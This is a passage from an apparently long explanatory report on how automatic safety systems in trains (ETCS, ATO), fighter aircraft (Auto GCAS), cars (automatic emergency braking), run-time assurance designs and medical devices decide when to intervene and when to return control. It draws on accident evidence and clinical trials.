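When ETCS returns control to the driver depends on why it braked. If the train has passed a point where it should have stopped, the emergency brakes stay on until it is stationary and the driver has acknowledged what happened. If the train braked because it lost its radio connection, a valid new message is enough to release the brakes. If there are several reasons for braking, the conditions for each must be met, and the driver may have to acknowledge them one by one.

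The driver must be ready to take over when the brakes release. If ETCS releases the service brake and the driver isn't braking, a train on a slope may start to roll. The driver must also return the power controller to zero before the motors can restart. ERA accepts the risk of rolling because it also exists without ETCS.

#### Overriding the stopping point

When a signal fails, a train may have to pass its stopping point. According to ERA's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)*, the signaller must first give the driver a formal instruction. The driver then checks the speed limit and selects the override, which can be selected only at or below a set speed. The override ends after a set time or distance, or earlier if the train passes the old stopping point or receives new permission to proceed. While it is in use, the driver is "fully responsible" for driving the train.

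Making ETCS more cautious is easier. Where the track manager allows it, drivers can select "slippery rail" as soon as they notice poor grip and inform the signaller afterwards. ETCS then assumes weaker braking and intervenes earlier. This asymmetry is sensible because wrongly selecting "slippery rail" mainly causes delay, while a wrong override could cause a collision.

A track manager can also set a *release speed*, a low speed at which a train may approach the stopping point without following the braking curve all the way. Without it, a long freight train might not get close enough to the end of a siding to clear the points behind it. AŽD wants to reduce the need for both functions because each shifts responsibility from ETCS to the driver.

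#### How drivers adapt

Drivers often add their own margin by letting the train coast and staying below the recommended speed curve in case something unexpected happens, according to *Defining and Evaluating the Comfort Braking Curve in European Train Control System* (Saoulidis, 2025), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with Dutch rail experts. The permitted speed curve is steep and close to the point where warnings start, so a driver who follows it exactly has little room for error.

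Saoulidis proposes a gentler curve with a constant deceleration of 0.5 to 0.6 metres per second squared. In a simulation of the line between Amsterdam and Utrecht, trains that followed it kept to the timetable and used less energy than trains driven as they are now. This may not hold on busier lines, where the extra braking distance matters more. The result still suggests that planners will overestimate capacity if they assume drivers brake as late as ETCS allows.

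### Evidence from accidents

Most of the accident evidence comes from crashes that train protection could have prevented. In Britain, trains passed red signals at Southall in 1997, killing seven people, and at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, killing 31. The Southall train's automatic protection equipment was switched off. According to the Rail Delivery Group, a British industry body, the inquiries led by John Uff and Lord Cullen recommended ETCS as superior to Britain's simpler Train Protection and Warning System.

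Many older systems check a train only at particular places. ERA compares a system that reacts only once a train has passed a red signal to "a parachute that opens up too close from the ground".

In 2013, a train derailed near Santiago de Compostela in Spain after entering a curve with a limit of 80 km/h at about 180 km/h. About 80 people died. The new high-speed line had ETCS, but its coverage ended before the curve, and ETCS was switched off on that train anyway. The older system in use didn't enforce the lower speed. The driver had been on the phone to a colleague and braked too late. At a guaranteed deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train needs about 1.9 km to slow from 200 to 80 km/h, so ETCS would have intervened well before the curve if it had been active there.

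In the United States, *positive train control* (PTC) does a similar job. It is designed to prevent train collisions, derailments from excessive speed, entry into track work zones and movement through wrongly set points. Congress required it on many lines in 2008, weeks after a commuter train whose driver had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Railways finished installing PTC on about 57,500 route miles at the end of 2020.

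The NTSB counted about 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented, which killed about 300 people, or roughly six a year. The count relies on investigators' judgment of what PTC would have done. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the rules, it estimated that they would cost about twenty times the value of their safety benefits. Each intervention costs little, but equipping a whole network is expensive, and the case for it is weaker where serious crashes are already rare.

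Train protection also can't help if the wheels have no grip. In 2021, a train approaching Salisbury in England slid past a red signal on slippery rails with its emergency brakes on and hit another train. A system that intervenes earlier leaves more distance for such a slide, but no correction factor covers every rail condition.

### Automatic driving under ETCS

Railways are adding automatic train operation (ATO) to ETCS to run more trains, keep better time and save energy, according to ERA (2024). ATO controls speed, stops the train accurately at platforms and can operate the doors. ERA classifies these as non-safety functions because ETCS still enforces the speed and distance limits. ATO can use the normal brakes but can't command the emergency brakes.

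Only the driver can switch on this form of automatic driving. ERA's *Automatic Driving (AD)* states that the driver is then not responsible for the train's movements but still has some tasks, such as telling the train to skip a stop when instructed. ERA's *Automatic driving mode* says that ETCS still gives "full protection against overspeed and overrun". ERA added automatic driving to its drivers' handbook in September 2025, according to *Explore the new Generic ETCS Driver’s Handbook* (2025).

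This arrangement separates routine authority from emergency authority. ATO may drive for hours without human approval, but if it approaches a stopping point too fast, ETCS brakes the train just as it would for a human driver. Engineers can therefore improve the driving software without having to prove that it will never make a dangerous speed or distance error.

DB Cargo, the German freight operator, tested ATO over ETCS on a heavily loaded freight train and found the concept generally workable. But weaknesses in how the system controlled the train raised safety concerns, and the test drivers had to intervene.

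ETCS relies on the signalling system to determine which track is free of other trains, but it can't detect obstacles such as a fallen tree or a person on the line. Many driverless metros avoid the problem with fenced tracks and platform doors, which would be impractical on most main lines. Developers are therefore training neural networks to recognise people and objects in images from cameras and other sensors. R2DATO, a European research project that began in 2022, includes work on such systems. In 2025 and 2026, obstacle detection on main lines was still mostly in development and trials.

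Obstacle detection has to work at long range. Even at a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a train at 160 km/h needs almost a kilometre to stop, and a curve or bad weather may hide an obstacle until it is much closer. At high speed, detection may therefore often reduce the severity of a collision rather than prevent it.

A learned detector can be allowed to brake a train without being able to raise the speed and distance limits that ETCS enforces. However, ETCS can't correct a detector that misses a person on the track, and in a train without a driver, nobody on board would be watching for one. A single false detection does less harm than a missed person, but frequent false detections would delay trains and could tempt an operator to make the detector less sensitive.

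## Last-moment takeover in fighter aircraft and cars

ETCS can stop a train more than a kilometre early because a needless stop does little harm. A fighter pilot may dive towards the ground several times in one flight, and a driver in a city repeatedly closes on other cars, so a machine that intervened with margins that large would make both jobs impossible. Engineers therefore leave the person in control until close to the last safe moment. The machine acts only then and hands control back as soon as the danger has passed.

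Waiting also makes it clearer whether the pilot or driver needs help. People who have seen the danger normally act well before the last safe moment, so someone who still hasn't acted probably hasn't noticed it or can't respond. But if the machine waits and its action fails, there is no time to try anything else.

### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is designed to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. These crashes usually happen because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. They account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. Six earlier warning systems hadn't changed the F-16's accident rate per flight hour, said Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory. A warning can't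 help an unconscious pilot, and pilots ignored or switched off warnings that came too early.

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, Auto GCAS finds its position by satellite and inertial navigation, scans the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. It also continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. As long as this path clears the profile by a small buffer, the pilot keeps control. If the path doesn't clear it, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Before the takeover, converging arrowheads appear on the pilot's display and an audible warning sounds. Auto GCAS follows fixed rules and uses no learned model.

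The system hands back control as soon as it calculates that the aircraft will clear the terrain. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or add to it. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 g and recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. If a pilot were still unconscious when the system handed back control and the aircraft began another dive, the system would have to intervene again.

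*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The unconscious student could not respond to the cockpit warnings, "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", or to the instructor, who called three times from another aircraft for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

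### Why the trigger is a time and not a height

The height an aircraft needs to recover from a dive depends on its speed and how steep the dive is. In the table's invented example, an aircraft flying at 390 knots with its wings already level pulls up at 5 g, 0.8 seconds before the last safe moment.

| | 10-degree dive | 60-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost in the pull-up | 50 feet | 1,600 feet |
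| Height at takeover | 140 feet | 2,000 feet |
| Time to impact at takeover | 1.2 s | 3.6 s |
| Time left before the last safe moment | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |

A system that always took over at 2,000 feet would interrupt the shallow dive about 17 seconds before the last safe moment, while one that always took over at 140 feet would be far too late for the steep dive. A fixed time to impact wouldn't work either, because the system must take over about three times as long before impact in the steep dive as in the shallow one. The engineers measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, although Air Force Magazine describes the trigger as a time to impact.

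The F-22 uses a simpler version, with the same recovery manoeuvres but a preset height instead of the terrain scan. This version was easier to install, but a single preset height can't suit both dives in the table.

### Setting the threshold with test pilots

Researchers tested when pilots would choose to pull out of a dive to find out how late the system should act. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing and their own anxiety.

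Alert pilots pulled up no later than about 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment, so engineers concluded that a takeover after that point wouldn't bother them. According to Air Force Magazine, the engineers designed the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left, when it is too late for a pilot to recover unaided.

At this point, a warned pilot has almost no chance of acting in time and the danger is very likely to be real, both of which favour automatic action in the earlier calculation. However, the 1.5 seconds came from pilots who knew they were flying at the ground as part of a test, and a pilot on a low-level mission may accept a smaller margin. Auto GCAS therefore has a second mode with smaller buffers, which interferes less with the pilot but gives less protection.

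### Why avoiding unwanted takeovers came first

According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the engineers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. To avoid doing harm, the system doesn't act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when it detects a fault in equipment it depends on. To avoid interfering, it doesn't act during landing, and the pilot can switch it off.

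Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise put preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft, because a system protects nobody once pilots have turned it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to get it turned off. Suppose a system that acts late prevents 98% of crashes, and one that acts earlier would prevent 99.5% if every pilot left it on. If acting earlier leads one pilot in ten to switch the system off, it prevents only about 90%.

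This ordering makes sense because the pilots could refuse the system. If they couldn't have refused it, the engineers might have accepted more false activations, although a sudden 5 g pull-up in close formation could itself cause a collision.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

In test flights that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro. Published counts of rescues in service differ, probably because they date from different years. The highest is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, from *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. An earlier announcement from the laboratory listed 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest rescue in July 2020.

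These counts are more convincing than most estimates of prevented accidents, because Auto GCAS acts only when a pilot has almost no chance of recovering alone. In 2016, the Air Force expected it to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life, and it has already saved more.

The F-35 has had the automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2019. The US Navy and Marine Corps plan to install it in their F/A-18s and have admitted that it could have prevented several fatal crashes, according to AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

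A related system that prevents collisions between fighters is harder to put into service. It chooses from nine manoeuvres instead of one, and the aircraft must coordinate their choices by radio. Engineers successfully tested it in combination with Auto GCAS in 2017, but the Air Force Research Laboratory later reported that it still lacked a fast, encrypted data link suitable for operational use.

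### From collision warning to automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the same principle to cars, usually after a collision warning. Fixed rules normally trigger the brakes, even when a learned model recognises the obstacle.

In the report's first braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared and needs 25 metres to stop. A machine that responds instantly can therefore wait until the car is 25 metres from the obstacle, or 1.25 seconds before impact. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels another 30 metres before braking, so the warning must come at 55 metres, or 2.75 seconds before impact.

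A driver can also steer, and the last safe moment for steering may come later than for braking. Moving 2 metres sideways at 6 metres per second squared takes about 0.8 seconds at any speed. The braking time *v*/2*a* grows with speed and exceeds 0.8 seconds above about 47 km/h. Below that speed, the car can wait until it is too late for the driver to swerve and still stop in time. Above it, the car must either brake while the driver could still swerve or brake later and only reduce the speed of the collision. The old Mercedes-Benz system did the latter, braking fully only 0.6 seconds before impact.

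### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars with a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. In 2022, PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator NHTSA, used data on 47 million vehicles and found reductions of 16% with a warning alone and 49% with both. In its 2025 update, PARTS found that the reduction from automatic braking rose from 46% in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% in those of 2021 to 2023.

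If the warnings and the automatic brakes detected the same dangers, drivers responded in time to only a third to a half of the warnings that mattered. The true share may be higher, because some cars with only a warning had older or cheaper sensors. Buyers who chose automatic braking when it was optional may also have been more careful drivers, which would make the system look more effective than it is. Even so, two large studies with different data both found that automatic braking roughly halves these crashes. That is much less than the 93% in the earlier calculation, which assumed that the brakes always prevent the crash.

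Cicchino also found that other vehicles ran into the back of cars with automatic braking 20% more often, perhaps because these cars stopped more abruptly than following drivers expected.

The benefit for pedestrians is smaller. In a 2022 study by Cicchino, cars with pedestrian detection hit pedestrians 27% less often, but the study found no measurable difference on dark roads without street lighting. PARTS found only a 9% reduction in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles.

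### Investigations of false braking

NHTSA opened two investigations of unexpected braking in February 2022. One covered about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints in nine months, mostly about braking while the driver-assistance system was controlling the car's speed. This speed control is a separate function from emergency braking, but a driver following the car can't tell which one applied the brakes.

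The other investigation concerned emergency braking in Hondas. When NHTSA extended it to nearly 3 million vehicles in April 2024, the agency had reports of 47 crashes and 93 injuries. Honda suggested that some drivers didn't understand the system's limits. Even if that is true, the problem remains, because a driver who doesn't know why the car has braked can't easily judge whether to override it.

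Americans drive about 280 million vehicles and have nearly two million rear-end crashes a year, so as a rough estimate, 3 million average cars would cause about 20,000 of those crashes. If automatic braking halves that number, it prevents about 10,000 crashes a year. Even if NHTSA heard of only one false-braking crash in a hundred, the total over several years would be 4,700. Automatic braking would still prevent far more crashes than it caused, but many of the crashes it caused would involve people who had been in no danger.

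### The US braking rule in 2026

A 2021 law requires new passenger vehicles in the United States to warn the driver of an imminent collision and to brake if the driver does not, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA's detailed rule, issued in May 2024, requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also activate at speeds up to 90 mph, even if they cannot prevent the crash.

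At 62 mph, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared must start braking 1.7 seconds before impact to stop in time. The driver could wait almost another second and still swerve clear, so some drivers will feel the car brake when they were about to steer around the obstacle. The rule therefore requires carmakers to build systems that predict danger earlier and more reliably than older ones did.

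Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, made on 24 November 2026, to move the deadline to September 2031, or 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA explains that some 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light, and it has asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the change an "unnecessary delay".

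Nearly all new cars already have some form of automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles. The pledge set a low standard, though. A system could meet it in a single test by slowing from 25 mph to 15 mph before hitting the target. Many current systems do much better, so the delay matters most for cars with the weakest systems and for pedestrians at night.

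### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of *run-time assurance*, in which a simple backup takes over from a controller that engineers can't fully verify, such as a pilot, a complicated program or a neural network. *GURU* (2026) traces a common version, the Simplex architecture, to work by Sha in 2001. A monitor watches the system, and a switch gives control to the verified backup at the last point at which the backup can still keep the system safe.

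Hobbs and colleagues explain this *recoverable region* with a car approaching a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 mph hasn't crashed yet, but nothing can stop it from doing so. At distance *d*, speed *v* and braking deceleration *a*, the car is in the recoverable region if

2*ad* − *v*² ≥ 0.

At 20 metres per second with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the edge is at 25 metres, as in the braking example.

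Many times a second, the monitor calculates where the main controller's next command would take the car. If the result is inside the recoverable region, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup brakes. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the main controller, a neural network, keeps commanding a speed of 20 metres per second. At 28 metres from the wall, the command would take the car to 26 metres, so the monitor allows it. At 26 metres, the same command would take the car to 24 metres, which is outside the recoverable region. The monitor rejects it, and the backup brakes, stopping the car a metre from the wall.

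The safety proof is short. The car starts inside the region, every command the monitor allows keeps it there, and so does the backup. The car therefore never leaves the region, whatever the main controller does. Engineers can retrain the neural network without repeating the proof.

The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup only has to maintain or recover safety. A car's backup can stop the car, whereas an aeroplane's needs a path the plane can keep flying, such as a circle.

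For a complicated system, engineers often can't write a formula for the recoverable region. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's path from the current position, as Auto GCAS does, although longer predictions are less accurate. Even a neural network can generate the recovery, because the monitor checks each one. If no new recovery is safe, the system follows the last one that passed.

Designers must also choose how abruptly to intervene and when to return control. Switching to full braking is simple but harsh. A *safety filter* makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the system recoverable. This is smoother, but it needs more computation and, in Hobbs and colleagues' simulations, starts slightly earlier. If a switching system returns control as soon as the vehicle is back inside the region, control may jump back and forth. Auto GCAS avoids this by continuing the recovery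 until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds only if the system starts inside the recoverable region. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car that needs 25 metres to stop, the car is immediately outside that region, and the backup can only reduce the speed of the collision.

The backup must also work as well as the monitor predicts. If a wet road limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the backup starts braking at 25 metres, the car hits the wall at 44 km/h. Designers can plan for the worst grip they expect, as railways do, but the car will then interrupt drivers on dry roads 15 metres earlier than necessary.

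Wrong measurements can make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation failure that leads Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and doesn't act when it detects a fault. Adding a second copy of the same software may not help, because both copies contain the same mistakes. *GURU* notes that the established defence in nuclear plants is to use different designs.

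If a neural network supplies a car's picture of the road, the proof covers only the obstacles that the network has detected.

The designers must also have listed every danger that matters. A backup that steers an aircraft away from the ground may send it into a forbidden zone or another aircraft, so separate backups can conflict. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such systems for cars check whether the car will collide or cross a road boundary, but not whether it can still complete its journey. A poor main controller could therefore trigger the backup every few minutes without violating the safety guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly recommend run-time assurance to supplement confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

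## Medical alarms and devices that treat on their own

In medicine, the time to impact ranges from seconds, when a heart stops pumping blood, to a day or more, when an infection spreads. Most hospital equipment sounds an alarm and leaves the treatment to staff. A few devices give the treatment themselves, usually because the patient may be at home, asleep or unconscious when the danger comes.

### How the alarm standard ranks urgency

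IEC 60601-1-8 is the international standard for alarms on medical equipment such as monitors, ventilators and infusion pumps. As in the industrial standards, an alarm's priority depends on how badly the patient could be hurt if nobody responds and how soon the harm would begin (IEC, 2006). The table gives the 2006 version, which IEC amended in 2012 and 2020.

| Possible result if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
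|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm |

The columns sort harm by how much time a person has to correct the problem by hand. "Immediate" harm can develop before there is usually enough time, "prompt" harm usually leaves enough, and "delayed" harm leaves more. The guidance to the standard, in Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, puts immediate harm at seconds to several minutes away, prompt harm at several to many minutes, and delayed harm at many minutes to hours.

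Suppose a patient recovering from surgery wears a blood oxygen sensor. The guidance lists mildly low oxygen as a prompt problem. If the manufacturer judges that it would cause reversible injury, the alarm gets medium priority and a yellow light flashes slowly. If the oxygen then becomes extremely low, the problem is immediate and can kill, so the priority rises to high, the light flashes red and the alarm sounds in bursts of ten pulses instead of three. In a draft of the 2020 amendment, described by O'Brien (2018) in *When is an Alarm not an Alarm*, a medium-priority alarm means that a nurse changing another patient's dressing replans the work, and a high-priority alarm means that the nurse interrupts it.

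The guidance recommends giving each alarm the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows. If every alarm has high priority, nurses can't tell which one to answer first. Under this advice, a manufacturer would not give mildly low oxygen high priority just because it sometimes leads to death.

Under the definition of "immediate", the most urgent alarms call a person to a problem that people usually can't correct in time. IEC therefore adds that equipment that treats patients should, where practicable, have automatic mechanisms to prevent immediate death or irreversible injury that the equipment itself would cause. For example, a ventilator can release the pressure if it rises dangerously in the patient's airway. This recommendation covers faults in the treatment, but it doesn't authorise a machine to treat a patient whose heart has stopped.

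### False alarms and short delays

Staff who hear too many alarms that need no action respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called *alarm fatigue*. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but each bed still produced 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. That rate from a single bed is more than the industrial guide EEMUA 191 considers manageable for one operator. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false.

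Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital and found that 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 80 deaths related to alarms between 2009 and mid-2012.

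Many alarms end by themselves within seconds, for example when a patient stops moving the arm with the sensor. A monitor that waits before sounding avoids these alarms. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009) observed 1,214 alarms in an intensive care unit and found that staff ignored 41% of them and another 36% had no useful effect. They calculated that a 14-second delay would remove half of the ignored and ineffective alarms, and a 19-second delay would remove two thirds.

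The delay also postpones every true alarm. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 percentage points for each minute without a shock. A 19-second delay would lower that chance by two or three points, which is hard to justify. The delay matters much less when oxygen is slightly low and harm is many minutes away. Even then, it helps a patient with a real problem only if fewer false alarms make the nurse respond at least 19 seconds faster.

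Alarm delays can add up to a total that nobody planned. IEC distinguishes the time equipment takes to determine that something is wrong from the time it then takes to signal it, and requires manufacturers to disclose delays. Suppose a monitor averages its readings over 8 seconds, waits 10 seconds to see whether the problem persists, and takes 5 seconds to send the alarm to a nurse's phone. The nurse learns of the problem 23 seconds after it began, and responding takes more time.

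#### Passing an alarm to a second person

The IEC uses *escalation* for an increase in an alarm's priority or apparent urgency. In hospitals the word also means sending an unanswered alarm to someone else. In an invented example, a nurse answers 70% of alarms within a minute, and the system sends the rest to a second nurse, who also answers 70% within a minute. After two minutes, 9% remain unanswered.

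If both nurses got every alarm at once, 9% would be unanswered after one minute, but each nurse would hear all of the other's alarms. With escalation, each would hear only 30% of the other's alarms. The choice depends on whether the patient can safely wait the extra minute. Both figures assume that the nurses are busy at different times. If both are at the same bedside emergency, alerting the second one helps very little.

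### Insulin pumps that stop before glucose is low

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose down, but too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures and occasionally death. The danger is greatest at night, when someone wearing an insulin pump may sleep through an alarm. Pumps with *predictive suspension* stop delivering insulin on their own when a glucose sensor indicates that glucose will soon be too low.

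The US Food and Drug Administration approved Basal-IQ, a system by the American company Tandem, in 2018. It fits a straight line through the last four glucose readings, taken five minutes apart, and extends it by 30 minutes. The pump stops delivering insulin if the line ends below 80 milligrams per decilitre or if the current reading is below 70, and starts again when glucose rises. If the last readings were 110, 105, 100 and 95, glucose is falling by 1 a minute and the forecast is 65, so the pump stops although the current reading is normal. The rule is fixed and uses no trained model.

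The pump has to act this early because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours. Once glucose is dangerously low, stopping the pump barely helps, and the wearer needs sugar, which the pump can't provide. The pump therefore has to stop insulin well before the latest time at which the wearer could still safely correct the low by eating sugar. Forecasting further ahead would allow an even earlier stop, but the forecast would be wrong more often because a meal or exercise can change the trend.

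In the trial of Basal-IQ, 103 people aged 6 to 72 used their pump for three weeks with predictive suspension and three weeks without it, in random order. The median time with glucose below 70 mg/dL was 3.2% without suspension and 2.6% with it, or about 46 and 37 minutes a day (Forlenza et al., 2018). Average glucose was the same in both periods, so the needless stops did no measurable harm, and the pump can reasonably act on an uncertain forecast.

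People at higher risk may benefit more. The SMILE trial (Bosi and colleagues, 2019) randomised 153 adults prone to low glucose. Over six months, those with predictive suspension had 3 episodes of severe low glucose, and those with an ordinary pump had 18. But the comparison group had no continuous sensor, so some of the benefit may have come from wearers seeing their readings.

Newer pumps also increase insulin automatically when glucose is high. This gives the pump more authority, because a false high reading could lead to an overdose, whereas a false low reading only interrupts delivery. Manufacturers therefore limit how much insulin the pump may add, and most still rely on the wearer to announce meals.

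### A shock the wearer can hold off

A wearable defibrillator is a vest with electrodes for people who may be at temporary risk of a fatal heart rhythm, for example in the months after a heart attack. The LifeVest, the most common model, follows fixed rules. If it detects such a rhythm, it vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders not to touch the wearer. The wearer can hold off the shock by pressing two buttons. Otherwise the vest delivers it, usually within a minute of detecting the rhythm.

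This is a time-limited veto, but unlike a missile operator's silence, the wearer's silence is evidence that the danger is real. The dangerous rhythm causes unconsciousness, so a wearer who doesn't press the buttons may have passed out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one detection in five is real, and that 95% of wearers with a real emergency don't press the buttons, compared with 5% of those with a false alarm. Not pressing them then raises the chance that the emergency is real from 20% to 83%. A wearer who holds the buttons and then faints lets go of them, which ends the veto.

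The test fails if the wearer sleeps through the siren or is awake but can't find the buttons. It also fails if a bystander presses them for a wearer who has collapsed, so the manufacturer instructs that only the wearer may press them.

The VEST trial (Olgin and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned 1,524 of 2,302 people with weak hearts after a heart attack to the vest. In that group, 20 people received an appropriate shock and 9 an inappropriate one, so the buttons did not prevent all needless shocks. Sudden death, which the vest should prevent, occurred in 1.6% of the vest group and 2.4% of the others, a difference that could be chance. Death from any cause occurred in 3.1% and 4.9%, but the vest can't easily explain a fall in deaths unrelated to heart rhythm. A more basic problem was that only 12 of the 48 people in the vest group who died were wearing it at the time.

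### The MADIT-RIT trial

An implanted defibrillator measures the heart rate continuously and can treat a dangerous rhythm in two ways, neither of which the wearer can veto. *Pacing* sends a short burst of rapid, usually painless pulses that may restore the normal rhythm. If that fails, the device gives a painful shock. Fixed settings determine how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before either treatment begins.

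Doctors used to set implanted defibrillators to act within a second or two. The devices then often treated harmless fast rhythms, which may start in the upper chambers of the heart. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), 8% to 40% of patients received inappropriate shocks.

In the trial, MADIT-RIT, Arthur Moss and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients who had weak hearts but had never had a dangerous rhythm to one of three ways of programming the devices. Treatment was "inappropriate" if the rhythm that triggered it did not come from the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. The treatment percentages refer to each patient's first appropriate and first inappropriate treatment.

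| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
| Wait at 200–249 beats a minute | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| of which pacing | 17% | 2% | 3% |
| of which shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
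| of which pacing | 18% | 5% | 2% |
| of which shock | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Inappropriate treatment fell by about three quarters or more in both new groups, as the researchers had hoped. Appropriate treatment also fell by more than half, yet patients did not faint or die more often. Many of the fast rhythms that the conventional devices had correctly identified would have stopped without treatment.

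A device can therefore identify a dangerous rhythm correctly and still act too soon. In the earlier formula for when a machine should act, *p* has to be the chance of harm if nobody acts. A designer who instead uses the chance that the device has identified the rhythm correctly will set the threshold for action too low. Waiting a few seconds is the easiest way to find out whether the rhythm will stop.

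In the delayed group, the wait was also shorter for more dangerous rhythms. At 180 beats a minute, most patients still have some blood flow, so the device could wait a minute before treating. At 250 beats a minute, it could wait only 2.5 seconds. This gives most of the benefit of waiting while barely delaying treatment of the fastest rhythms.

The deaths are harder to interpret because there were few of them and the trial's main purpose was to measure inappropriate treatment. There were about 34 deaths in the conventional group, 16 in the high-rate group and 21 in the delayed group. The risk of death was 55% lower in the high-rate group than in the conventional group. It was 44% lower in the delayed group, but that difference could be due to chance. The American College of Cardiology called the results "hypothesis generating".

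Nobody has established why fewer patients died. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*, the researchers suggested that fewer inappropriate shocks meant less damage to the heart. But the groups differed little in shocks and much more in pacing. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) cites evidence that shocks can weaken the heart, but describes the effect of pacing as less clear. Pacing, which patients barely notice, could be more harmful than designers had assumed.

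#### Later trials and current settings

Two other large trials also found that waiting reduces treatment, but only one found a clear drop in deaths. ADVANCE III (Gasparini and colleagues, 2013) randomised 1,902 patients to devices that acted after either 30 of 40 heartbeats were fast or 18 of 24. The longer count reduced treatments by 37%, with no clear difference in deaths. PROVIDE (Saeed and colleagues, 2014) tested higher heart-rate thresholds and longer waits in a trial of 1,670 patients, and found fewer shocks and a 30% lower risk of death. Tan and colleagues (2014) pooled six studies, some of them observational, and found that settings that reduced treatment were also associated with 30% lower deaths, and with no more fainting.

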